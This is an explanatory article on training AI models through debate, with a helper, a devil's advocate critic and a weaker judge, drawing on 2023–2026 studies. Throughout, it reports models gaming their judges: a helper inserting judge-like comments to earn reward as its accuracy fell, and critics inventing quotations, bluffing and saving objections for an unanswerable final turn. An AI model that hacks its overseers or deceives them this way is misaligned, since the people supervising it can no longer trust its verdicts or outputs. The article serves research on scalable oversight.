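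The same calculation for the label "wrong" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Suppose the helper writes 100 payroll programs, of which 80 are correct. A judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 80%. Her F1 is 0.89 for correct programs and zero for wrong ones, so her macro-F1 is 0.44. Another judge accepts 72 of the 80 correct programs and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Her accuracy is only slightly higher, at 84%, but her macro-F1 is 0.75.

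The table gives the macro-F1 of each judge when it saw only the helper's answer, when the helper also argued for that answer (consultancy), and when a critic took part as well (debate).

| Task | Helper and critic | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
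| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to seven points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. On the coding problems, replacing the critic with a second independent helper did not raise the score as much, so the benefit did not come only from giving the judge more text.

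Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points (apparently as a share of all verdicts), and the rate of rejecting correct answers hardly changed. When the helper argued alone, its explanations made the judge more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program failed or an example that didn't fit a proposed puzzle rule.

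Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. When it saw only the answers, it tended to reject correct ones, and the critic mainly made it accept more of them.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

The test of the first condition compared the critic's verdict on each answer with the verdict of a judge who saw only the answer. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the criticism came within three points of the critic's.

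This complicates the principle that evaluating something is easier than producing it. The principle held in all five pairings, where models solved 60 to 74% of the problems but scored 76 to 91% when they checked solutions. Debate still failed in two of the pairings. The judge can evaluate answers too, so an opponent is useful only if it evaluates them better than she does.

To test the second condition, the researchers read transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked anything out for itself. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the rate for the smallest Qwen judge fell from 67% to 53%. In debates, these two judges tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. A payroll owner who did the same would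 write down that the devil's advocate said eight hours and the helper said the contract allowed it, without running the night shift to check who was right.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. There were only five pairings, and the researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the successful pairings. The judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases whether it read the whole exchange or only the critic's opening statement. A developer who needs one verdict on one answer could save money by stopping after a single criticism. This may not hold for human judges. In a third of the mistaken verdicts in Michael's human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or just after changing her mind, before the debaters could correct her. The helper in the payroll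 dispute also needs a rebuttal if its defence depends on a clause the devil's advocate never mentioned.

### Is it a better judge, and is it a debate?

Readers of the paper raised two objections. One was that macro-F1 might automatically favour debate, because a judge scores higher on it by giving both verdicts about equally often. For example, if half the answers are correct and a judge guesses at random, her macro-F1 is 0.50 when she accepts half the answers but 0.40 when she accepts 90% of them.

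The researchers replied that this effect was small in their data. For the larger Qwen pair on code, a judge who accepted answers at random, but at the same rates as the actual judge, would score about one point higher with debate, while the measured gain was 14 points. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It rose by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings. Since balanced accuracy equals (1 + a − b) / 2, the helper's incentive to be right, a − b, rose by 0.26 to 0.29, which answers the objection for these three pairings.

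But a higher score than consultancy does not always show that debate helped the judge. When the researchers later added mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with a critic and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, was that a critic that is allowed to agree is not really an opponent, and that the set-up amounts to an elaborate grader. If the critic is honest and usually right, the fact that it disagrees is useful evidence even before it gives a reason. A devil's advocate that must always attack gives no such signal, so the judge has to rely on the content of the attack. The researchers accepted that they had tested a cooperative version and said they wanted to study competitive ones too.

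Their later figures suggest that the judges relied heavily on the critic's opinion. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Misplaced trust probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the problems that mislead a critic are likely to be harder for the judge too. But the researchers suspected that the judge often just endorsed the critic's view, even though its prompt told it to verify the solution. A judge with that habit would be easy to mislead for a model rewarded for doing so.

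### What persuasive arguments do to a judge

A model arguing alone can persuade people even when it is wrong. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, a lone adviser that was right persuaded 75% of the judges who initially disagreed with it, while one that was wrong persuaded 51%.

An opponent can argue against a misleading case, but that alone doesn't make the judge accurate. Suppose the payroll owner has a 60% chance of choosing the right program, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and a persuasive case, right or wrong, multiplies the odds of choosing the program it supports by five.

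| What she hears | Odds of choosing correctly | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 60% |
| Only the case for the right program | 7.5 | 88% |
| Only the case for the wrong program | 0.3 | 23% |
| Both cases | 1.5 | 60% |

The judge chooses correctly in about 56% of cases with one adviser who is right half the time (consultancy), and in 60% with two debaters. Debate beats consultancy here, but she learns nothing from it, because the two arguments cancel out and leave her with the opinion she started with. Debate can do better than that only if the argument for the right answer is stronger than the argument for the wrong one when equally skilled models make them.

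The human studies allow a rough comparison of how much debate helped judges choose correctly. Khan's judges went from 60% correct without help to 88% with it, which multiplies the odds of a correct choice by 4.9. The same calculation gives 1.9 for Carro's science questions and 1.4 for the COVID-19 claims. The gain was by far the largest in Khan's study, where debaters could prove what they said with certified quotations from a text the judge couldn't see. The questions and models also differed between studies, so the quotations may not explain all of the difference.

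More skilful debaters might increase the advantage or reduce it. Khan and colleagues tested this by having 20 versions of several models debate each other, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. They rated persuasiveness on Elo, the scale used in chess. As with reward-model scores, the difference between two Elo ratings gives each side's chance of winning. Each model received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If the first is 200 points higher, the judge should choose correctly 76% of the time when the model debates a copy of itself.

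More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer, so the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. When the judge heard from only one adviser, however, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate.

This is the most encouraging evidence that persuasive skill can help the judge, but it comes from debates about stories hidden from the judge, with certified quotations. Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results when they had judges discuss a question among themselves. In groups of similar judges, minorities gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when the minority with the right answer had been more confident. The reverse was true in groups that mixed different kinds of judges.

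## What happened when opposing models were trained in this way?

A judge who does well in a single debate may do worse over a training run, because the models learn from every verdict what she will accept. Researchers who train opposing models therefore check whether the helper's answers become more correct and whether the judge can still tell correct answers from wrong ones. In the main runs of 2026, a language model picked the winner and the tasks were mathematics problems with known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about a person judging work that nobody can check.

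### Two earlier attempts

Anthropic tried debate training in 2023 with versions of its Claude 2 model. In the experiments, which Radhakrishnan described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two debaters argued for opposite answers to questions about a story the judge couldn't see, and neither saw the other's argument. The debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

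But Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers and found no strong sign that better debaters made it more accurate, so the improvement seems to have come from the judge's own training. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%.

Arnesen and colleagues kept their judge fixed and trained only the debaters. Their starting model won 31% of its debates against other versions from the same run, and the final model won 67%. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the final model debated each other than when two copies of the starting model did. The researchers also trained a lone adviser to persuade the same judge. The adviser became more persuasive too, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

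After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as the starting model, while the adviser seemed to quote less and mostly repeated itself. Versions of the debater that did well with the training judge also did well with a different judge (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for the adviser was 0.51, which suggests that it had partly learned the training judge's quirks.

Most of the benefit of debate came from hearing a case for each answer, and rebuttal seems to have added little. Over the whole of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one adviser and 77% of the time after a debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read a separate case for each answer, written by advisers who never saw each other's work.

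Neither experiment could show whether this training makes a helper's answers more accurate, because the researchers chose which answer each debater defended. A debater assigned a wrong answer could get better at defending it but couldn't switch to the right one.

### A stronger helper and a weaker judge

In a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the helper choose its own answer. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both the helper and the devil's advocate. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers used half the problems for training and half for testing.

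The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a smaller model that stayed frozen throughout. It got 66.7% of the test problems right when solving them itself. The helper started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was evaluating a model that was better at math than it was. The researchers wanted this because people supervising very capable AI systems would be in the same position.

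The researchers compared three sources of reward for the helper. In the simplest runs, a judge read the helper's solution and voted on it. In the debate runs, the judge also read an opponent's criticism. A last run rewarded the helper for matching the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. The other runs used the known answers only to measure progress.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on test problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
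|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a devil's advocate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The three runs without an opponent differed only in their random seeds. Three of the debate runs limited the criticism to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the fourth gave the devil's advocate different instructions. The researchers combined the four debate runs because their accuracy developed similarly.

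Without an opponent, the helper's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with reward models. The helper learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

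Trained against a devil's advocate, the helper learned more slowly, but its accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. It still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same tricks.

The win rate can stay steady while both models keep changing, so Kenton and colleagues also matched helpers against slightly earlier and later versions of the devil's advocate. The helper kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and the devil's advocate until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear sign that the models were cycling through the same strategies.

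The judge also stayed reliable for much longer. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well its verdicts tracked correctness, fell steadily without an opponent and held up with one. It may not hold up indefinitely, since Kenton and colleagues refer to a rate of decline even for the normal judge with a devil's advocate when they compare judges of different strengths.

### What "45% of the gap" means

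Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training on known answers. The calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The initial gap was small, so 45% of it is about two more correct answers per hundred problems. The upper limit also comes from a single run, so another run might have given a noticeably different percentage.

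The researchers put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident. The calculation treats every attempt as independent, although attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If each problem had four attempts that always gave the same result, there would be only a quarter as much information, the margin of error would double, and the probability would drop to about 93%. The calculation also ignores ordinary variation between training runs, which matters with only three runs on one side and four on the other.

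Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the higher peak, which they could find only because they had the answers. A developer training a model to write payroll programs would see the reward going up but wouldn't know when the programs had started to get worse. Stopping too early would lose some of the improvement, and stopping too late might lose all of it. She wouldn't have to guess when to stop if the method reached a good level and stayed there.

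The two results may have the same cause. The researchers suspect that the peak was higher because the judge stayed reliable, giving the helper more time to learn mathematics before persuasion became the easier way to earn reward. They have not established this, and they do not know why accuracy levelled off below that of the run trained on known answers.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve a problem by itself and had to rely more on the models' output.

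Without an opponent, the helper quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a devil's advocate slowed the damage, and letting the helper rebut the criticism slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the helper was almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal showed no benefit, probably because one criticism was already enough to keep that judge reliable.

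The weakened judge started out less reliable than the normal one, but with a rebuttal its reliability declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, which fits the earlier point that an inaccurate judge can still teach the helper.

It is less clear why the rebuttal helped. The judge paid more attention to mathematical detail when it read a rebuttal, but the rebuttals relied heavily on capital letters and accusations against the devil's advocate. The researchers call the result a tentative sign that extra turns help.

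### Models told to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the reward could overcome bad instructions. They told the helper to give wrong answers. In one run with the weakened judge, they also told the devil's advocate to defend bad solutions and attack good ones.

At first the helper followed its instruction to give wrong answers, though sometimes clumsily. In one solution, it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training went on, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was close to that of a helper with normal instructions. The researchers think solving the problems was an easier way to win than defending wrong answers.

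The helper recovered with or without an opponent, so the recovery is not evidence for debate specifically. Adding the devil's advocate again raised the helper's peak and made the judge more reliable. When both models had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, the helper's peak was about as high as in a normal debate, but the judge was less reliable. Training had not stopped the devil's advocate from inventing errors, and the judge accepted many of them as real.

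Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this was a mild test. A model can learn to ignore an instruction in its prompt, but it might give up deceptive behaviour learned in earlier training much less easily, particularly if that behaviour already won verdicts.

### What the devil's advocate costs

The debate runs needed more training steps to reach their peak because of the shared batches and lower learning rate described earlier. In each round, the model also had to write a criticism and the judge had to read it. Developers have to maintain more complicated training software as well.

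The finished helper answers alone, so this training doesn't make it more expensive to use. The choice is between a slower training run that can safely continue and a faster one that has to stop at a point nobody can identify. For mathematics problems with known answers, rewarding correct answers directly worked better than both, so neither is worth using there.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, having the helper write its solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. The helper's accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary run without an opponent, and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that following the format took some of the model's effort away from the mathematics.

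### A helper that improved while its judge got worse

A second research team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, which Kenton and colleagues discuss in their paper. The helper and the devil's advocate were both Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems that is easier than the one Google DeepMind used. The team ran each setting once, with a single random seed.

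The researchers tried two kinds of debate. In the shorter one, the devil's advocate criticised the helper's solution and the judge decided. In the longer one, the helper replied and the devil's advocate then had a second turn. The researchers also trained one helper with no opponent and another on the known answers.

With the small judge, the helper improved in every run. Both debate runs ended with results between those of the run with no opponent and the run on known answers, as the researchers had hoped. When they replaced the small judge with a copy of the Qwen model, the differences between the runs largely disappeared. That judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so an opponent could do little to improve its judgments.

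In the longer debates, the small judge's verdicts agreed with the known answers far less often after the first 50 updates, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The devil's advocate had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. The Qwen judge deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

The helper still kept improving. A judge that rejects most correct solutions, like the strict judge of payroll programs, can still be useful for training if it rejects wrong solutions even more often, but not once it rejects everything.

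The researchers present their results as early signs, not as a fair comparison of methods. They had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the prompts for the helper with no opponent. They also did not test an untrained devil's advocate, so they could not tell how much the advocate's training had contributed.

### Why did the two teams get different results?

Both teams found that the helper became more accurate. They disagree about why the judge stayed reliable in one experiment and became less so in the other.

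The second team blames the rules of the debate. Its devil's advocate gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a good one, and always spoke last. The team therefore expects the same behaviour from other models and on other tasks.

Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them, so it had little left to learn in either role. They think this is why the second team limited each piece of the model's writing to 768 tokens, to hold it back. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and let their models reason at length in private.

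The difficulty of the problems could plausibly have this effect. If a helper is right 95% of the time, the devil's advocate is attacking a correct solution in 19 out of every 20 rounds, and can win those rounds only by misleading the judge. At the start of the Google DeepMind runs, about a third of the solutions were wrong, so the devil's advocate could often win by pointing out a real mistake.

But Google DeepMind's preliminary runs support the second team's explanation. These runs rewarded the devil's advocate in the same way, and without a length limit it soon won almost every round. Kenton and colleagues report that the helper's accuracy then collapsed. Harder problems and stronger models did not prevent this, but a strict word limit did. The second team's limit was 768 tokens, or roughly 580 words, almost four times the longest criticism allowed in Google DeepMind's successful runs.

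The rules therefore explain at least part of the difference. The experiments can't show how much the problems contributed, because the teams also used different models, judges and training methods. It would help to rerun the second team's experiment with criticisms of at most 100 words, and then with harder problems, changing one thing at a time.

### Does the devil's advocate need training?

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues trained the helper against a fixed critic, an existing model that was only told to criticise. If this worked as well as an opponent trained to win, developers could avoid much of the cost and instability of training one. But the helper did no better than it had with no opponent, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that the devil's advocate has to learn alongside the helper.

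Arcadia Alignment found the opposite with its method, which selects answers and criticisms instead of training the models. For each of 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each criticism. A weaker model was the judge.

When the judge saw no criticism, selecting harder for its approval made the chosen solutions less accurate on the programming and proof questions. Adding an ordinary criticism largely prevented this. Choosing the most effective criticism or rebuttal instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference to the helper's accuracy. Including any rebuttal raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

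Arcadia Alignment checked whether the helper would have done just as well with more time to think. On programs and puzzles, debate worked better than giving the helper an equivalent number of extra tokens, but it worked worse on proofs.

In *RLAC*, trained critics worked better than fixed ones, in line with Google DeepMind's result. *RLAC*'s untrained critic found fewer real errors as the helper learned to get past the critic's usual tests (section two). Arcadia Alignment's method couldn't show this effect because it only selects among solutions that an unchanged model has already written, so the helper can't learn, over thousands of problems, what a particular critic tends to miss.

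A fixed critic may therefore be good enough at first but become less useful as training continues. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its selection may have been too weak to show the value of a better critic, and that noise would have hidden small effects. Its critic also had to write without reasoning first, so it sometimes listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. This made the judge suspicious.

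### A run that failed to learn

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on a more elaborate game called prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator assigns each one a probability of being true, and the prover picks one to examine next, ideally one where the estimator is badly mistaken. They continue until they reach a claim simple enough for an outside checker to settle. Unlike a devil's advocate, the estimator is rewarded for giving accurate probabilities, not for defeating the prover.

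Guan and Hou used questions about long stories, with a larger language model as the checker. Their main models had only about a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not learn reliably either.

A transcript from the three-billion-parameter model shows part of the problem. The prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim it was supposed to break down, and the estimator gave each a probability of about one half, even though it could read the story. The checker's verdicts on such claims were noisy, so both models had little to learn from.

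Guan and Hou argue that this is a basic mismatch, in which a game can reward honesty in theory without giving real models a signal they can learn from. They also say that the failure was not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence for this is weak, because the prover hardly changed during training. It was updated only once every five rounds, or at most 20 times in a run of 100 rounds. The experiment shows that small models can fail to learn the game at all, but not what they would do if they learned to play it well.

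The failure helps in interpreting the more successful runs. Kenton and colleagues used a much simpler game and started with models that could already solve most of the problems and write a readable criticism. Models may need that level of ability before they can learn anything from the verdicts in debate training.

### Human judges and tasks without known answers

None of these runs used people to choose the winner during training. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, since their judge model had been trained on earlier human verdicts. In 2023, Radhakrishnan listed experiments with human judges as a next step.

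The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* proposes a way to train debaters with a human judge but gives no results from a completed run. The judge would question two debaters and then say how confident she is in which one is right. If she is 75% confident that the first debater is right, it would receive a small positive reward and the other a small negative one. The debaters would have to support factual claims with evidence she can check, such as a scientific paper or a program she can run.

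*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic alongside a model that writes text, on tasks that have no known answers. A judge rewards the critic for identifying a real weakness, getting the writer to act on the criticism, and improving the aspect it criticised. Because the critic succeeds when the writer improves, it has no incentive to make good work look bad. A devil's advocate rewarded for winning could have that incentive, so the critic's success would not show that such a devil's advocate can be trusted on these tasks.

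Kenton and colleagues intend to try debate on tasks of this kind next. They suggest training small models with a small judge, then using a more capable model, not used in training, to measure whether the helper has improved. This would catch tricks that work only on the small judge, but it could miss tricks that work on both. Liu and colleagues found tricks that carried over in this way when their model invented requirements that also fooled judges it had never trained with.

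The second team's run of 100 updates cost about $250 in computing. Paying people one dollar to judge each of its 51,200 debates would have cost about 200 times as much.

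## What does the devil's advocate learn to do, and can it be kept useful?

The devil's advocates in both 2026 training studies learned to win votes when there was no error. The one in the Google DeepMind study also learned to point out real errors, often in much the same language, so the judge had to check each objection to tell whether the error was real.

### True and false objections

In the Google DeepMind runs, the devil's advocate often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. Kenton and colleagues saw it settle on two main kinds of criticism. Some criticisms pointed out steps the helper had skipped or claims it had not justified, and the judge found these convincing. Others quibbled with the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex.

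One transcript shows the scheme working as intended. The helper had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and it gave an answer of about 15.86. The devil's advocate objected, in fewer than 100 words, that this value required a cubic equation to have three positive solutions, but the equation had only one real solution. The objection was right (the true minimum is about 15.97), and the judge checked it and ruled against the helper.

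In another transcript, the helper correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence. The devil's advocate objected that the helper's formula might fail when the first term is zero. The helper had already checked that case separately, and the judge rejected the objection after working through the algebra. In both transcripts, the devil's advocate claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions, so a judge could not have told the two criticisms apart by tone.

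The tactics got worse when the judge was weaker. Against the judge that could hardly solve a problem by itself, the devil's advocate mostly bluffed. It routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the helper had misread the question, and it added bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Nearly all of its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes.

The second team's devil's advocate, which learned to condemn every solution harshly, also learned to delay its criticism in the longer debates. It first agreed that the solution looked correct, leaving the helper nothing to rebut, then declared the solution wrong in the final turn, when the helper could no longer reply.

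### Why it pays to object

The devil's advocate earns 1 − r, so it gains whenever a vote goes against the helper, whether or not the helper is right. Suppose it writes four criticisms of a correct payroll program. Two admit the program is correct, and a third raises a quibble that convinces nobody, so all three earn 0. The fourth raises a quibble that wins one vote out of eight and earns 0.125. The fourth scores above the average of about 0.03, so training makes it more likely and the honest admissions less likely, even though the devil's advocate lost every time. Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern with objections to a problem's wording, which occasionally earned a fraction of the reward but rarely won a majority of the votes.

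Telling the devil's advocate to be honest did not change this. Kenton and colleagues' usual instructions called it an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and told it to explain the decisive error if there was one and otherwise confirm that the solution was correct. An alternative version told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that the solution was right. If it found no error, it was to direct the judge to the part most worth checking. After training, both versions produced the same nitpicking. The instructions affected how the model behaved at the start, but training reinforced whichever behaviour the reward favoured.

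The judge also had instructions to ignore persuasive language and a warning that the devil's advocate would look for flaws even in a correct solution. The weakened judge was still easy to sway, and the researchers did not test these instructions separately, so nobody knows how much they helped the normal judge.

The second team also blames the order of the turns. Whoever speaks last can make a claim that nobody will answer. In the payroll case, the devil's advocate could say in its final turn that the program ignores overtime. The helper could disprove this by pointing to one line of code, but it has no turn left. The LessWrong discussion *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety* describes holding arguments back for the last speech as a known problem in human debate. Many debating competitions forbid new arguments in the final speeches for this reason.

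But the devil's advocate can bluff even when it doesn't have the last word. When Kenton and colleagues gave the helper a rebuttal, the devil's advocate's criticisms stayed much the same. In one of these debates, it asked the judge to look closely at the helper's calculus without naming any mistake. The helper replied that the calculation was standard, which helped the weakened judge rule correctly.

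### Limiting what it can say

The best-supported remedy is Kenton and colleagues' word limit, which stopped the devil's advocate from winning by writing at length. Training stayed stable with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At the 150-word limit, the devil's advocate became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the helper remained accurate.

A word limit removes the advantage of length, but it doesn't make the devil's advocate more honest, since an invented quotation can be short. It also excludes some useful criticism. The error in the night shift's pay can easily be explained in 50 words, but an error that appears only when sick leave, a bonus and a backdated pay rise fall in the same month might need a page of worked figures. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limits prevent the devil's advocate from fully explaining subtle errors, even when the explanation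 could help the judge. They still expect debate training to result in judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players in some way.

They also tried allowing draws in preliminary runs. Those runs did no better than training without an opponent, and some did worse.

The second team has proposed simultaneous closing statements, so that neither side could adapt to the other's, but has not yet reported a test of them. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes experiments that used simultaneous speeches in the rival-answer form. Neither debater was shown the other's argument, partly because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. This prevented either debater from having the last word, but it also meant they couldn't answer each other's specific points.

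Simultaneous closing statements would only partly solve the problem in the attack form. The devil's advocate could no longer tailor its last statement to the helper's, but it could still save a new objection for that statement, and the helper still couldn't reply. The rules would also have to forbid new objections in closing statements, and something would have to enforce that rule.

### Making false objections expensive

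Another of the second team's untested proposals is a large penalty when the helper can show that a criticism is spurious. The size of the penalty matters. Suppose the devil's advocate earns 1 for naming a real error, loses k for a false one and gets 0 for conceding. If it thinks an error is real with probability p, naming it pays only if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k).

With a penalty of 1, the devil's advocate should speak up when it is more than 50% sure. Raising the penalty to 4 raises that threshold to 80%, so it would keep quiet about an error it was 60% sure of. The firm's owner would want to hear about that error, because running one shift through the program takes her a minute.

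Even a well-chosen penalty requires a way to establish that a criticism was false. If the same judge decides, the criticisms that fooled the judge escape the penalty. The helper's claims aren't enough either, because it has an incentive to call every criticism false.

Software can easily detect some falsehoods. In the debates about hidden stories, it checked that every quotation was genuine. A similar check could reject any of the devil's advocate's quotations that do not appear in the helper's answer, but it would not catch a false claim about what the answer means.

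The devil's advocate also has no reason to concede unless conceding earns some reward, as noted in the LessWrong discussion. But if the reward is too large, the devil's advocate may stop looking for errors that are hard to find.

### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the devil's advocate could learn more from a reward based on the truth. They froze the helper and used the known answers to train only the devil's advocate.

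In one version, the critic received a reward for correctly classifying the helper's solutions as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other, it received a reward when the judge reached the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones. It improved at this too, but slowly.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. The judge may base its decision on the solution and ignore the criticism. Good and bad criticism then earn the same reward, and the critic learns nothing from the difference. Or the judge may be too noisy, and the same criticism succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. The researchers left finding the cause to later work. The rewards in the two versions are not directly comparable.

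Kenton and colleagues observe in their project summary that convincing a language-model judge is often easier than solving the task. That may be true for a helper whose judge accepts answers readily, but such a judge makes it harder for a critic to show that an answer is wrong. Developers may therefore need a judge that changes its verdict for good reasons, as well as a critic that can recognise errors.

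### Critics that earn a reward for being right

The table compares the devil's advocate with other kinds of critic, whose rewards depend in some way on whether their criticism is true.

| Kind of critic | When it earns a reward | Can a false objection pay? | What developers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The judge rejects the answer | Yes, if it fools the judge | A judge |
| Critic trained on known answers | The judge reaches the right verdict | No | Known answers and a judge |
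| Critic trained on human preferences | People prefer its criticism | Yes, if it fools the people | People who can assess criticism |
| Critic with an outside test | The test confirms the error | No, if the test is reliable | A test for each claimed error |

A truthful critic doesn't always object, so the fact that it objects is itself evidence of an error. Suppose a third of the helper's answers are wrong, and the critic objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. An objection then raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 33% to 82%. If a devil's advocate attacks every answer, its objection leaves that chance at 33%.

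In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 as a critic of computer programs. Contractors inserted errors into programs and described them, so the researchers had known errors to look for. People then compared criticisms of the programs, and the researchers trained the critic on those choices. On errors that language models had made naturally, people preferred the critic's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time. The critic also caught more errors than paid reviewers did.

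But the critic sometimes invented errors, and these could mislead the people using it. People working with the critic caught about as many errors as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. If the payroll owner or a programmer could check the warnings, this would be better than accepting them all.

In prover–verifier games, the adversary instead writes deceptive answers of its own. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, using the known answers, and repeated the process.

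Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The sneaky prover had no reason to attack a correct answer, and every trick it found was used to train the verifier. The Google DeepMind judge, by contrast, stayed frozen while the devil's advocate learned its weaknesses. The prover–verifier game needs known answers to assign rewards and train the verifier, so it can't be used directly on tasks that nobody can grade.

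An outside test like the one in *RLAC* doesn't require a complete answer. The critic gains nothing by arguing eloquently, because the checker doesn't read its argument, but it still has to learn where to look for errors. When the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write biographies, the share of correct facts first fell from 65.3% to 64.1%, because the critic kept picking minor errors or facts that were true. The share then rose to 88.9% as the critic improved.

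The result depended on the checker. In runs with a smaller model, the untrained model got 61.9% of its facts right. Training with the real checker raised this to 81.7%, but training with random verdicts instead resulted in 60.7%.

The payroll owner could use this method for the night shift, because running the program settles the question, but not to decide whether the contract pays by clock time. A developer could combine the methods by testing checkable claims and leaving the rest to the judge, so persuasion could decide fewer disputes.

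### Does the devil's advocate need training at all?

Developers could avoid many of the tricks a critic learns in training by using an existing model as the critic and not training it further. Results from Arcadia Alignment suggest that such a critic is good enough, but Google DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest that it isn't.

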